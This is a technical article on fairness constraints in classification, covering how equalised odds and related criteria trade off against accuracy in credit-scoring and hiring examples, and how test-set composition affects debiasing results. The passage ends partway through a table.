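# Equal error rates and overall accuracy: when fairness constraints cost accuracy and when debiasing raises it

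## Error parity, accuracy and the make-up of a test set

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories. For example, it might sort loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters, or chest X-rays by whether they show pneumonia. Most classifiers today come from machine learning, in which a program fits the rule to training data, which are past cases with known answers. The program usually does this by minimising the average error over those cases, a method called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Below, "standard training" means ERM with no extra step to make the result fair or to remove a bias. After training, developers measure accuracy, the share of cases the classifier gets right, on a separate test set.

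A classifier with high overall accuracy can still make far more mistakes about one social group than about another. Researchers have therefore proposed error-parity requirements, under which some error rate must be equal across groups, but they disagree about how much accuracy these requirements sacrifice. On data from the same population as the training data, an error-parity constraint often lowers the best attainable accuracy and cannot raise it, because it only narrows the choice of classifiers. Yet researchers who "debias" models, training them to disregard a misleading feature such as gender or the background of a photograph, often report higher accuracy than standard training gives. Differences in what the test sets contained explain much of this apparent conflict.

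### The definitions on one table of counts

Let Y be a case's true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), Ŷ the classifier's prediction and A the group, also 0 or 1. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier marks positive. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it marks positive. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity as alternatives to the older idea of demographic parity:

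- Equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for both y = 1 and y = 0. True positive rates match, and so do false positive rates.
- Equal opportunity: the same equation for y = 1 only. False positive rates are free to differ.
- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, whatever the true labels.

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists separation, error rate balance and disparate mistreatment as synonyms for equalised odds. It also warns against using equal opportunity when false positives cause the harm. For example, when a firm predicts which employees to dismiss, a false positive is a good employee who loses their job.

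*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) uses a hypothetical mortgage lender to show how the three definitions differ. The lender has 8,000 applicants, 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 young workers, and considers three classifiers.

| | Experienced, repaid | Experienced, did not repay | Young, repaid | Young, did not repay |
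|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Approved by classifier A | 600 | 1,200 | 60 | 540 |
| Approved by classifier B | 1,400 | 1,200 | 140 | 540 |
| Approved by classifier C | 1,400 | 400 | 140 | 460 |

Classifier B approves 70% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in both groups, so equalised odds holds. Its overall approval rates still differ, at 43% for experienced workers and 34% for young ones, because a third of experienced workers repay but only a tenth of young workers do. Classifier C approves 30% of each group and 70% of the repayers in each, which satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity. But it wrongly approves 10% of experienced non-repayers and 26% of young ones, so it fails equalised odds. Classifier A meets all three definitions but is useless, because it approves 30% of everyone, whether or not they repay.

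A group with base rate p has an approval rate of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If two groups with base rates p₀ and p₁ have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR). Bargh and colleagues prove that equalised odds and demographic parity can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the classifier approves positives and negatives at the same rate.

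Hardt and colleagues criticised demographic parity on two grounds. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. Equalised odds always permits a perfect predictor, but it usually makes imperfect predictors less accurate, even when the data are sound.

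Error rates can also be equal but high. The lender could make classifier C satisfy equalised odds by approving about 622 additional experienced workers who will not repay. This approach, called levelling down, would make the false positive rate 26% in both groups and reduce accuracy from 81% to 73%, without making any young applicant better off.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Group and label together divide any test set into four cells, the four columns of the table. Overall accuracy is the sum, over the cells, of each cell's share of the test set times the classifier's accuracy there:

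accuracy = Σ w(a, y) × acc(a, y)

Here w(a, y) is the share of test cases with group a and label y. Accuracy in a positive cell is the group's true positive rate, and in a negative cell it is one minus the group's false positive rate. For classifier C, the sum is 0.25 × 70% + 0.50 × 90% + 0.025 × 70% + 0.225 × 74.4% = 81%.

The weights come from the test set. If the bank tested classifier C on a balanced set with 2,000 applicants in every cell, its accuracy would be 76%, even though the classifier had not changed. On the original set, young repayers have a weight of 2.5%, so if C rejected all of them, its accuracy would fall by less than two points.

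The calculation assumes that only the number of cases in each cell changes, not what those cases are like. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) work out the consequences of this assumption in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, using the example of a hospital whose model satisfied equalised odds on 2019 data before a disease became more common in one demographic group. If sick and healthy patients in that group each still look as they did before, the true and false positive rates stay the same, so the model still satisfies equalised odds, but demographic parity is generally lost. For example, if a third of the young workers had repaid instead of a tenth, classifier C would have approved 40% of them and still only 30% of the experienced workers.

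Equalised odds also makes accuracy less dependent on the make-up of the test set, within limits. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, write a model's expected loss as the same four-cell average and note that if the groups have equal losses within each label, the average doesn't depend on how the positives, or the negatives, divide between the groups. It can still change with the overall share of positives, unless the model is equally good at both labels. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, go further and treat the unfairness gap as a slope, which measures how much a model's overall rates change with the mix of groups in the sample. If a model gives positive predictions to 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, its overall rate of positive predictions falls in a straight line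 from 80% to 40% as group 1 grows from none of the population to all of it. The steepness of the line, 0.4, is the demographic parity gap. The same holds for equal opportunity if the overall true positive rate is plotted against group 1's share of the positives.

### Aligned and conflicting examples

In debiasing research, a bias attribute is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of waterbirds, which are mostly photographed over water. A classifier may learn to recognise the water and ignore the beak and wings, and then miss a waterbird standing on land. The bird on water is a bias-aligned example, and the bird on land is a bias-conflicting one. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines these terms using the unintended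 rule that predicts from the bias attribute alone. Examples the rule gets right are aligned, and the rest are conflicting.

Nam and colleagues call an evaluation set unbiased when it contains the same number of examples for every combination of label and bias attribute. The share of conflicting examples in such a balanced set is half with two labels and two attribute values, and 90% with ten labels and ten matching attribute values.

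When the bias attribute is the protected group, the aligned and conflicting examples fill the same four cells that equalised odds compares. Makar and D'Amour built such a case from chest X-rays. They sampled their training data so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Women with pneumonia and healthy men are then the aligned cells; men with pneumonia and healthy women are the conflicting ones. Equality of true positive rates sets women with pneumonia against men with pneumonia. Equality of false positive rates sets healthy women against healthy men. Each equation pairs an aligned cell with a conflicting cell, so a model that does much worse on conflicting examples must break at least one of them. (Strictly, this needs the labels to be in the same proportion among aligned and conflicting examples, as they are here.)

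The same arithmetic applies when the bias attribute is the water behind a bird in a photo. Higher accuracy on birds whose background conflicts with their type is then a gain in robustness rather than fairness, because the groups being compared are not groups of people.

### Where two models change places

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a standard model gets 98% of aligned examples right and 40% of conflicting ones. A debiased model gets 92% and 80%. If c is the share of conflicting examples in the test set, then

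standard accuracy = 98 − 58c

debiased accuracy = 92 − 12c

When conflicting examples make up 5% of the test set (c = 5%), the standard model is more accurate than the debiased one, at 95.1% to 91.4%. In a test set of 1,000, debiasing loses 57 correct answers on the 950 aligned examples and gains 20 on the 50 conflicting ones. At c = 50%, the debiased model is more accurate, at 86% to 69%, because debiasing loses 30 correct answers and gains 200. The two models are equally accurate when c is about 13%. In general, this crossing point is the loss in accuracy on aligned examples divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on conflicting ones, here 6 / (6 + 40).

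Both results are valid. A test set with 5% conflicting examples gives a fair estimate of performance on a population with the same share, and someone deploying a model on that population has a reason to prefer the standard model. The problem arises in model selection. Lee and colleagues found that earlier debiasing studies had trained on data with at most 5% conflicting examples. A developer who holds out a random slice of such data to choose between models will compare them almost entirely on aligned examples, and will tend to pick one that does poorly on a balanced test.

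The X-ray study shows a similar crossing with real images. Makar and D'Amour tested their models on six mixes, in which the share of pneumonia patients who were women, and of healthy patients who were men, ran from 10% to 95%. The standard network did best on the training mix, and its performance dropped quickly as the correlation weakened or reversed. A network with a penalty designed to keep its loss stable across mixes did worse on the training mix but better on the mixes that differed most from it. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which depends on how well a model ranks positives above negatives. The 13% formula does not apply to it directly because it is not a simple average over cells.

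One way to avoid choosing weights is to report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the cell where the model is least accurate. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe training and test data as two different weightings of the same subgroups, and point out that preparing for the worst possible weighting means minimising the loss on the worst subgroup. In the invented example, if accuracy is uniform among the conflicting cells, worst-group accuracy is 80% with debiasing and 40% without it. The drawback is that the comparison can depend on a cell with very few people in it.

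*Beyond Invariance* (2022) describes equalised odds, optimality on balanced data and stable loss across mixes as nearly equivalent when the correlation is purely spurious. In the X-ray case, this means that sex and pneumonia affect the image separately and do not interact, so the signs of pneumonia can be read without knowing the patient's sex. Makar and D'Amour prove that the best model among those with stable loss then satisfies equalised odds, although the most accurate model on the skewed training population generally does not. They acknowledge that the condition can fail. Heart conditions, for example, look very different in a child's electrocardiogram and an adult's, so the patient's age matters when reading one.

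### How a test set can differ from the training data

A test set can differ from the training data in its mix of groups, the quality of its labels, or how strongly the bias attribute correlates with the label.

A change in group mix between training and test data can by itself make a fairness constraint seem not to reduce accuracy. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 records from the Adult income dataset, 5% of them women, and tested them on a set that was half women. Standard training reached 74.8% accuracy, and adding a demographic parity penalty raised this to 76.2%. But standard training with the groups reweighted towards the test mix reached 77.5%, 1.3 points more than with the penalty. The penalty had only partly compensated for the shortage of women in the training data. It is unclear how large this effect usually is.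 In another of their experiments, with the same dataset and training size but only 1% women, reweighting raised the accuracy of standard training only from 82.3% to 82.4%.

Label quality is a different problem, because the recorded label decides both which cell a case falls into and whether a prediction counts as correct. Suppose a firm's records wrongly list 20 of 100 suitable applicants from one group as unsuitable. A model that accepts all 100 is 80% accurate against the records but 100% accurate in reality. Error rates calculated from those records are also wrong. Bargh and colleagues consider objective labels realistic for loan repayment, where a bank can check what happened, but urge caution where the label is a past human decision, such as whom to hire.

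The strength of the spurious correlation can change even when the proportions of each group and each label stay the same. If half the patients in a test set are women and half have pneumonia, the set may consist entirely of aligned examples, entirely of conflicting ones, or of any mixture of the two. In real data, the group mix or the share of positive labels often changes as well, and a method that works for one kind of shift may not work for another. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found that the methods improved accuracy for the worst-served subgroups under some kinds of shift but not others.

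## Credit scores: the cost of equalised odds when the data are sound

Loan repayment is a convenient label for studying how much equalising error rates reduces accuracy, because a lender can check later whether a borrower paid. If the training and test cases also come from one population, any difference in accuracy comes from the constraint itself, not from wrong labels or a changed mix of cases. Hardt and colleagues measured this effect on American credit scores.

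### The lender and its five rules

Their data were 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which run from 300 to 850 and predict credit risk. They counted people as defaulters if any of their accounts went unpaid for 90 days or more during the next 18 to 24 months. The protected attribute was race, with four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. A "positive" is someone who does not default, and a positive prediction means the person gets a loan.

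At a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, about 82% of people do not default. Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender that breaks even at that score, so lending to someone who defaults costs it 82/18 (about 4.6) times as much as refusing someone who would have paid. If a repaid loan earns 18 units and a default loses 82, a loan repaid with probability p has an expected profit of 18p − 82(1 − p) = 100p − 82, which is positive only if p is above 82%.

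They then worked out the most profitable way to lend under each of five rules.

| Rule | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Set each race's cutoff where 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | Use one cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approve the same share of non-defaulters in each race | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Approve the same share of non-defaulters, and the same share of defaulters, in each race | 80.2% |
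| Demographic parity | Approve the same share of people in each race | 69.8% |

Ignoring race cost the lender almost nothing, but it did not equalise errors. Under both the race-blind and the maximum-profit rule, black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than others did. Under demographic parity, they found it easier. Equal opportunity cost 7.2% of the profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost, and equalised odds cost 19.8%.

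These figures are shares of profit, with the two kinds of error weighted 82 to 18, so they don't translate directly into points of accuracy. They are also stylised, and a real lender's losses could be quite different. They are based on default on any account, which is much more common than default on a particular new loan (about 2% at the same cutoff). Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between equalised odds and equal opportunity more clearly.

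### Imposing equalised odds on a finished score

The method changes the decisions made from the score but not the score itself, an approach called post-processing. It requires the score distributions of defaulters and non-defaulters within each group, and each applicant's group must be known when the decision is made. The method has four steps.

1. Draw each group's ROC curve. Every possible cutoff gives a false positive rate and a true positive rate, and the curve plots the second against the first as the cutoff moves from strict to loose.
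2. Fill in the region under the curve. A lender that picks between two cutoffs at random gets rates on the straight line between their two points, so it can reach any point in the curve's convex hull (the smallest region without dents that contains the curve).
3. Keep only the points that lie in every group's region. Equalised odds requires all groups to sit at the same point, so these are the only candidates.
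4. Choose the most profitable of them, and find for each group a cutoff, or a random mixture of two cutoffs, that lands on it.

On a given population, accuracy depends only on each group's true and false positive rates, so choosing a classifier means choosing a pair of these rates for each group. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) extends the method to several fairness rules at once.

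An invented example shows why the randomising is necessary. In a group that is hard to predict, a strict cutoff gives a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 50%, and a looser one gives 30% and 80%. If the lender applies each cutoff to a random half of the group, the rates are 20% and 65%. Suppose no single cutoff does better at a false positive rate of 20%. In an easier group, one cutoff gives 20% and 80%. To match the harder group at 20%, the lender has to lower the easier group's true positive rate from 80% to 65%. It could apply a strict cutoff (10% and 60%) to a random seven-eighths of the easier group and a very loose one (90% and 100%) to the rest. Applicants above both cutoffs always get a loan, those below both never do, and those in between have a one-in-eight chance.

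This denies loans to 15 of every 100 good applicants in the easy group and helps nobody in the hard group. At each false positive rate, the upper edge of the shared region is the lowest of the groups' curves, so the group that is hardest to predict sets the limit for everyone. In the credit data, the white majority had the most accurate scores. A lower curve means that the score is worse at distinguishing a group's defaulters from its non-defaulters, not that the group defaults more.

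Equal opportunity loses less accuracy than equalised odds because it requires only equal true positive rates. The lender can stay on each group's own ROC curve, using one fixed cutoff per group and no randomising. It can then use its better predictions for white applicants, which makes it harder for white defaulters to get a loan than for minority defaulters. Equalised odds forbids that difference. In the credit data, it also made lending more cautious, so loans became slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race.

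Hardt and colleagues defend the cost as an incentive for lenders to improve their predictions. Under the maximum-profit rule, a lender may not find it worthwhile to learn how to judge a small group, and the group's good applicants suffer as a result. Under either of the error-parity rules, the lender loses money instead, and it can respond by collecting better data, which applicants cannot do. The incentive is much stronger under equalised odds, because one badly predicted group, however small, worsens the results for all the others. But the argument depends on the lender being able to improve its predictions, and until it does, equalised odds makes it turn away creditworthy people.

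Hardt and colleagues prove that there is no better way to reach equalised odds than adjusting a finished score, provided the score is the true probability of repayment given everything known about the applicant, including the group. If the score is imperfect, the extra expected loss is at most 2√2 × d, for losses between 0 and 1. Here d is the largest difference, across all cutoffs and all combinations of group and label, between the share of people above the cutoff under the score in use and the share under the ideal score. A difference of one percentage point therefore adds at most about 0.028 to the expected loss.

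### The constrained optimum and the unconstrained one

The direction of these results was predictable. Let F be the set of all classifiers that use the given features, and let C be the set of classifiers in F that satisfy a fairness constraint.

The best classifier in C is also in F, so it is no more accurate than the best classifier in F.

The same two-line argument applies to profit or any other single measure of performance. It holds only if both classifiers are evaluated on the same population and the same labels, so it doesn't apply to a test set with a different mix of cases. It also compares the best possible classifiers, and training on limited data may produce neither.

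In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) prove that the lowest attainable error rate is a convex function of δ, the largest gap allowed between groups. The result holds for demographic parity and equal opportunity, among other measures. Each further reduction of the same size in the gap therefore raises the error rate by at least as much as the one before, so closing half of the gap loses at most half as much accuracy as closing all of it.

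### When parity is free

The constraint causes no loss if the best classifier already satisfies it, as a perfect predictor always does for equalised odds. For imperfect predictors, the loss tends to fall as predictions improve, and Hardt and colleagues expected the 7.2% loss from equal opportunity to shrink with a better score. Parity can also cause no loss when some gap between groups is allowed. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, note that if the best classifier's gap in approval rates is already within the permitted δ, it remains the best under the constraint.

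An imperfect classifier can satisfy equal opportunity exactly, but the conditions are demanding. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) works them out for a single feature that is normally distributed within each combination of group and label. Three quantities must be the same in both groups:

- the distance between the average positive and the average negative, measured in standard deviations of the positives
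- the ratio of the positives' spread to the negatives' spread
- the base rate

Credit scores may be higher in one group. If every member of one group scored 50 points more, a classifier that used group membership could raise that group's cutoff by 50 points. The condition that base rates be equal is harder to meet, since groups often differ in the share of their members who repay.

Hardt and colleagues describe how an unprejudiced score based on sound data can violate equalised odds. Suppose the chance of repaying depends only on income, in the same way for every race, and one race has higher incomes. Income is then the best possible score. But repayers of the richer race also have higher incomes than repayers of the poorer one, so a larger share of them passes any cutoff. To satisfy equalised odds, the lender must adjust the score by race.

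They compared this with a second scenario, in which the best score uses race itself, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, as evidence about repayment. Here equalised odds removes what looks like profiling. They chose the numbers so that labels, groups, best scores and fair scores had exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Parity therefore lowers accuracy by the same amount in both, and nobody can tell from the size of that loss whether the constraint is stopping a lender from profiling or making it treat people with equal incomes differently.

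### The most accurate thresholds under parity

Let ηₐ(x) be the probability that a person in group a with features x is truly positive. With no constraint, the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible, predicts positive whenever ηₐ(x) is above 1/2. Zeng and colleagues show that the most accurate classifier under a parity constraint keeps this form but gives each group its own threshold. For demographic parity, with p₁ and p₀ the two groups' shares of the population, the thresholds are

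group 1: 1/2 + t/(2p₁)

group 0: 1/2 − t/(2p₀)

The number t is the smallest adjustment, in either direction, that brings the gap within the permitted level. It is positive if group 1 would otherwise receive positive predictions at the higher rate. (One corollary in the 2024 paper prints the shift without the 2 in the denominator, but the general formula behind it agrees with the version here.) For equal opportunity, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the counterpart in the same notation. Let qₐ be the share of the whole population that is both in group a and truly positive. Then the thresholds are

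group 1: 1 / (2 − t/q₁)

group 0: 1 / (2 + t/q₀)

The lender in the credit study fits the same scheme. Its errors have unequal costs, so its starting point is 82% instead of 1/2.

The smaller group's threshold moves further because each decision changes a small group's approval rate more. Suppose group 1 has 900 people, group 0 has 100, and t is 0.036. Under demographic parity the thresholds move from 50% to 52% for the large group and 32% for the small one. Approving one more person in the small group raises its approval rate by one percentage point. A person at the new threshold has a 32% chance of being positive, so approving them loses 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 correct predictions on average. To lower the large group's rate by one point, the lender must refuse nine more people. Each has a 52% chance of being positive, so each refusal loses 0.04 correct predictions on average, and nine lose 0.36.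 Since both ways of narrowing the gap lose the same number of correct predictions, no other pair of thresholds closes it with a smaller loss of accuracy.

Equal opportunity depends on the number of true positives in each group. If half of each group is positive, the same t gives thresholds of about 52% for the large group and 37% for the small one. The small group's threshold falls less than before because approving someone who is unlikely to be positive does little to raise the true positive rate.

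Separate thresholds may be unlawful where they would matter most. As Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, point out, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex, and the common interpretation is that it rules out different models for different groups. Zeng and colleagues also derive the best rule for a classifier that may use group membership in training but not when it makes a decision. For demographic parity, the threshold for a person with features x becomes

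1/2 + (t/2) × [P(A = 1 | x)/p₁ − P(A = 0 | x)/p₀]

People whose features are typical of group 1 then face a higher threshold, whichever group they belong to. This rule can't be more accurate than the best rule that can use group membership and allows the same gap in error rates, because classifiers that ignore the group are a subset of those that can use it. It still treats people according to their probable group, which may not satisfy those who object to group-specific thresholds.

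Zeng and colleagues also prove that the most accurate classifier under parity on one population is the most accurate classifier without any constraint on another. The second population is the first with the number of positives in each group multiplied by one minus that group's threshold, and the number of negatives multiplied by the threshold. The distribution of features among each group's positives and among its negatives stays the same. With thresholds of 52% and 32%, the large group's positives are multiplied by 0.48 and its negatives by 0.52, and the small group's by 0.68 and 0.32. If the base rates were originally 50% and 30%, both become about 48%. On a test set with that mix, the original constrained classifier would be more accurate than the original unconstrained one.

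### What makes the trade-off cheap

The constraint changes predictions only for people whose chance of being positive falls between the old threshold and the new one, so the loss of accuracy depends on them. In the example, the small group's threshold fell from 50% to 32%. Approving a person with a 48% chance of being positive lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.04, while approving a person with a 33% chance lowers it by 0.34. Exact parity therefore reduces accuracy only slightly if few people fall between the thresholds, or if most of those who do are close to 50%.

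Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, study how quickly accuracy recovers as the fairness requirement is relaxed. They write the accuracy at tolerance δ as the accuracy under exact parity plus a population average. This average counts |2η − 1| for each person whose prediction changes as the rule loosens from exact parity to δ, and zero for everyone else. The people whose predictions change lie next to the threshold for exact parity, where each changed prediction adds the most accuracy. So if many predicted probabilities are concentrated there, a small tolerance recovers a lot of accuracy.

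This means that relaxing the rule slightly can recover a relatively large amount of accuracy, even though exact parity may still reduce accuracy substantially. For a given level of unconstrained accuracy, including people near the strictest threshold reduces accuracy the most, so a population with many of them loses more accuracy under exact parity and regains more when the rule is slightly relaxed.

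Sakata and Fukuchi turned the result into a training method that learns features which push predicted probabilities towards the strictest threshold while keeping them accurate. They tested it for demographic parity on two sets of face photographs, the Adult income data and the COMPAS criminal-justice records. They scored each method by the area its trade-off curve covers, with larger areas being better. Their method beat threshold adjustment on all four datasets, by 0.82 to 0.73 on the CelebA photographs but only by 0.80 to 0.79 on Adult, where the difference was well within the variation between runs. A method that needs retraining for every new tolerance did better than theirs on two of the four. They leave equalised odds to future work, but cite an earlier proof by Woodworth and colleagues that post-processing can fall short of the best accuracy under that constraint. That proof is compatible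 with the optimality result of Hardt and colleagues, because their result starts from the true probabilities, while a trained model only estimates them.

### Thresholds estimated from limited data

With 301,536 scores, Hardt and colleagues could reasonably treat the distributions as known. Most developers have far fewer cases, and they must estimate the error rates being compared from the smallest subsets of their data. If a group has only 50 negatives and a true false positive rate of 20%, the standard error of the measured rate is almost 6 percentage points. A cutoff that exactly equalises the groups' error rates on one sample may therefore leave a clear gap on the next. Jiang and Dobriban also report that threshold estimates can be very sensitive to noise.

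Small groups suffer most from this. Sharma and colleagues estimate the best attainable trade-off from predicted probabilities and group labels alone, so that developers can see how much of a method's loss is unavoidable and how much a better method could recover. They also give an upper limit on how far the estimated threshold for demographic parity is off on average. The main term of that limit is proportional to

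(1/pₐ) × √((1 − pₐ)/(pₐN))

where pₐ is the group's share of the population and N is the number of cases used to estimate the thresholds. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, this is 81 times as large as for a group that makes up the other 90%. The actual error may be much smaller than the limit, but the small group is also the one whose threshold has to move furthest.

Estimation error can also change which group loses accuracy. Fallah and colleagues study a single linear model that must serve two groups. They measure unfairness as the difference between the groups' average squared errors, so their results don't apply directly to equalised odds. A planner chooses a weight for each group's error, and the model with the lowest weighted error is one point on the frontier between fairness and accuracy. A model fitted to a finite sample has a weighted error at least as high, so it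 generally lands inside the frontier. But even a small rise in weighted error can combine a larger rise for one group with a fall for the other, so the planner may get a different compromise from the one she chose.

The error along the whole frontier shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. If similar features predict the outcome in both groups, Fallah and colleagues advise collecting more cases from the group with the greater weight and the more variable features. If the groups differ greatly and the planner has no other information about their features, it is better to sample them in roughly equal numbers. An extension to logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, shows the same uneven effects.

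Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, had already found that methods which equalise groups on the training data often fail to do so on new data. They ran nine experiments, on data including German credit records, COMPAS and medical spending. In each, they split the data into training and test sets in 100 different ways, trained random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees), and applied three debiasing methods, including the equalised-odds adjustment. Fairness varied widely across the splits in nearly all the experiments. Many of the debiased classifiers were less fair on the test data than the originals, although the methods are meant to raise fairness with little or no loss of accuracy. In four experiments, no method reached full parity.

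Part of this is an unfair test of equalised odds. Six of the nine experiments measured whether predictions were equally reliable across groups, for example whether the same share of people with negative predictions turned out to be positive, which the equalised-odds adjustment does not aim to achieve. But the COMPAS experiment measured false positive rates, which the adjustment does aim to equalise, and it left both fairness and accuracy essentially unchanged.

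Agrawal and colleagues explain the scatter as a trade-off between bias and variance. A classifier that must satisfy an equality on the training sample depends more on that sample's chance features, so its results vary more between samples. They found that partial debiasing, which stops short of full equality on the training data, can give fairer results on new data than full debiasing. It also tends to lose less accuracy, since closing the last part of the gap reduces accuracy the most.

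## Hiring records with missing or mislabelled applicants

The lender lost profit under error parity because its data were sound. If training records misrepresent one group, the classifier that is most accurate on those records may do poorly on the real population, and a parity constraint can then raise accuracy on that population. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out when this happens in a simple mathematical model, with hiring as one of their main examples.

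### The model and its two corruptions

An employer wants to predict which applicants are suitable. A share r of them belong to a disadvantaged group B and the rest to group A. Each group has its own best classifier. If one rule were best for both, the employer could learn it from group A alone, and bad records for group B would do no harm. The model makes three assumptions about the true population:

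- The best classifiers accept the same share p of each group.
- A share η of applicants, below one half, turn out the opposite of what the best classifier predicts. This share is the same in both groups.
- These exceptions occur at random, so no feature reveals who they are.

It follows that the two groups have equal base rates. (Here η is a single noise rate, unlike the individual probabilities ηₐ(x) in the credit example.)

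Group A's records are accurate. Group B's records suffer from one or both of two corruptions:

- Missing positives: each suitable applicant stays in the records with probability β and otherwise disappears from them. This could happen if suitable people in group B have other options and seldom apply.
- Mislabelled positives: each suitable applicant's label changes to "unsuitable" with probability ν. This could happen if a biased manager scored the old applications.

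Missing positives are a form of selection bias, and mislabelled ones are a form of label bias.

### Why standard training can reject a whole group

Suppose there are 4,000 applicants, a quarter of them in group B (r = 1/4). The best classifier accepts half of each group (the "strong" applicants), rejects the other half (the "weak" applicants), and misclassifies 20% of people (η = 0.2). The records include only a tenth of group B's suitable applicants (β = 0.1).

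| | A, strong | A, weak | B, strong | B, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, true population | 1,200 | 300 | 400 | 100 |
| Unsuitable, true population | 300 | 1,200 | 100 | 400 |
| Suitable, in the records | 1,200 | 300 | 40 | 10 |
| Unsuitable, in the records | 300 | 1,200 | 100 | 400 |

Four out of five strong applicants in group B are suitable, but in the records the unsuitable ones outnumber the suitable ones by 100 to 40. A model that minimises errors on the records therefore rejects everyone in group B, both strong and weak.

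This happens whenever (1 − η)β is less than η, which in the example means β below 25%. If applicants are mislabelled rather than missing, it happens when ν exceeds 37.5%. Noise makes the problem much worse. If the best classifier were perfect, no strong applicants in group B would be unsuitable, and standard training would still accept them even if very few remained in the records.

Under equal opportunity, rejecting everyone in group B adds more errors on the records than it avoids. A model that does this has a true positive rate of zero in group B, so it must also reject every suitable applicant in group A. Rejecting group B's strong applicants avoids 60 errors on the records, but rejecting group A's strong applicants adds 900. The most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity on the corrupted records is also the best classifier for the true population.

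| | Accuracy on the true population | Accuracy on the corrupted records |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2,900 of 4,000 (72.5%) | 2,900 of 3,550 (81.7%) |
| Equal opportunity | 3,200 of 4,000 (80%) | 2,840 of 3,550 (80%) |

On the employer's own records, the constraint lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, in line with the rule for a single population. An employer who tested both models on a random sample of those records would therefore wrongly choose the unconstrained one.

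### When the constraint recovers the best classifier

With missing positives, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

The first term is the net gain from accepting strong applicants in group A, and the second is the net gain, on the corrupted records, from accepting strong applicants in group B. In the example, they sum to 0.45 − 0.03 = 0.42. Multiplying this by the 2,000 strong applicants in the true population gives 840, the number of records the best classifier gets right beyond those a model that rejects everyone gets right.

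The condition is easiest to meet when group B is small and the labels are not very noisy. If group B makes up a quarter of applicants, recovery works for every β above zero as long as η is below 3/7. If group B makes up just under half, η must be below 1/3 to guarantee this.

Blum and Stangl's proof has four steps.

1. The best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the corrupted records. Both corruptions affect group B's suitable applicants at random, whether they are strong or weak, so the true positive rate doesn't change. In the example it is 400/500 before the corruption and 40/50 after it. Both are 80%, the same as in group A.
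2. Any other classifier rejects some strong applicants, accepts some weak ones, or does both. If it does both within one group, a swap can improve it without changing its true positive rate. With η = 0.2, it could reject four more weak applicants and accept one more strong one. On average it loses 0.8 suitable applicants and gains 0.8. But it now correctly rejects 3.2 unsuitable people it used to accept, and wrongly accepts only 0.2 more. Repeated swaps leave a classifier that errs in one direction only.
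3. When both groups' classifiers err in one direction only, equal true positive rates force them to err in the same direction and by the same amount.
4. The number of errors on the records then rises or falls in a straight line as that amount grows. The minimum must lie at an end of the line, so the winner is the best classifier, a model that rejects everyone, or a model that accepts everyone. The condition above guarantees that the best classifier beats rejecting everyone. When only positives are missing, accepting everyone never wins.

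With mislabelled positives, the same argument gives the same condition with 1 − 2ν in place of β. If the records also omit some of group B's unsuitable applicants, accepting everyone can have the lowest error on those records, so the general theorem has two inequalities. If group B is at most a quarter of applicants and η is below 1/3, both inequalities hold for any amount of corruption short of losing or mislabelling all the suitable applicants.

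### Which remedies work for which corruption

Blum and Stangl compared equal opportunity with other remedies. The table shows which remedies recover the best classifier and includes one correction to their findings on demographic parity.

| Remedy | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
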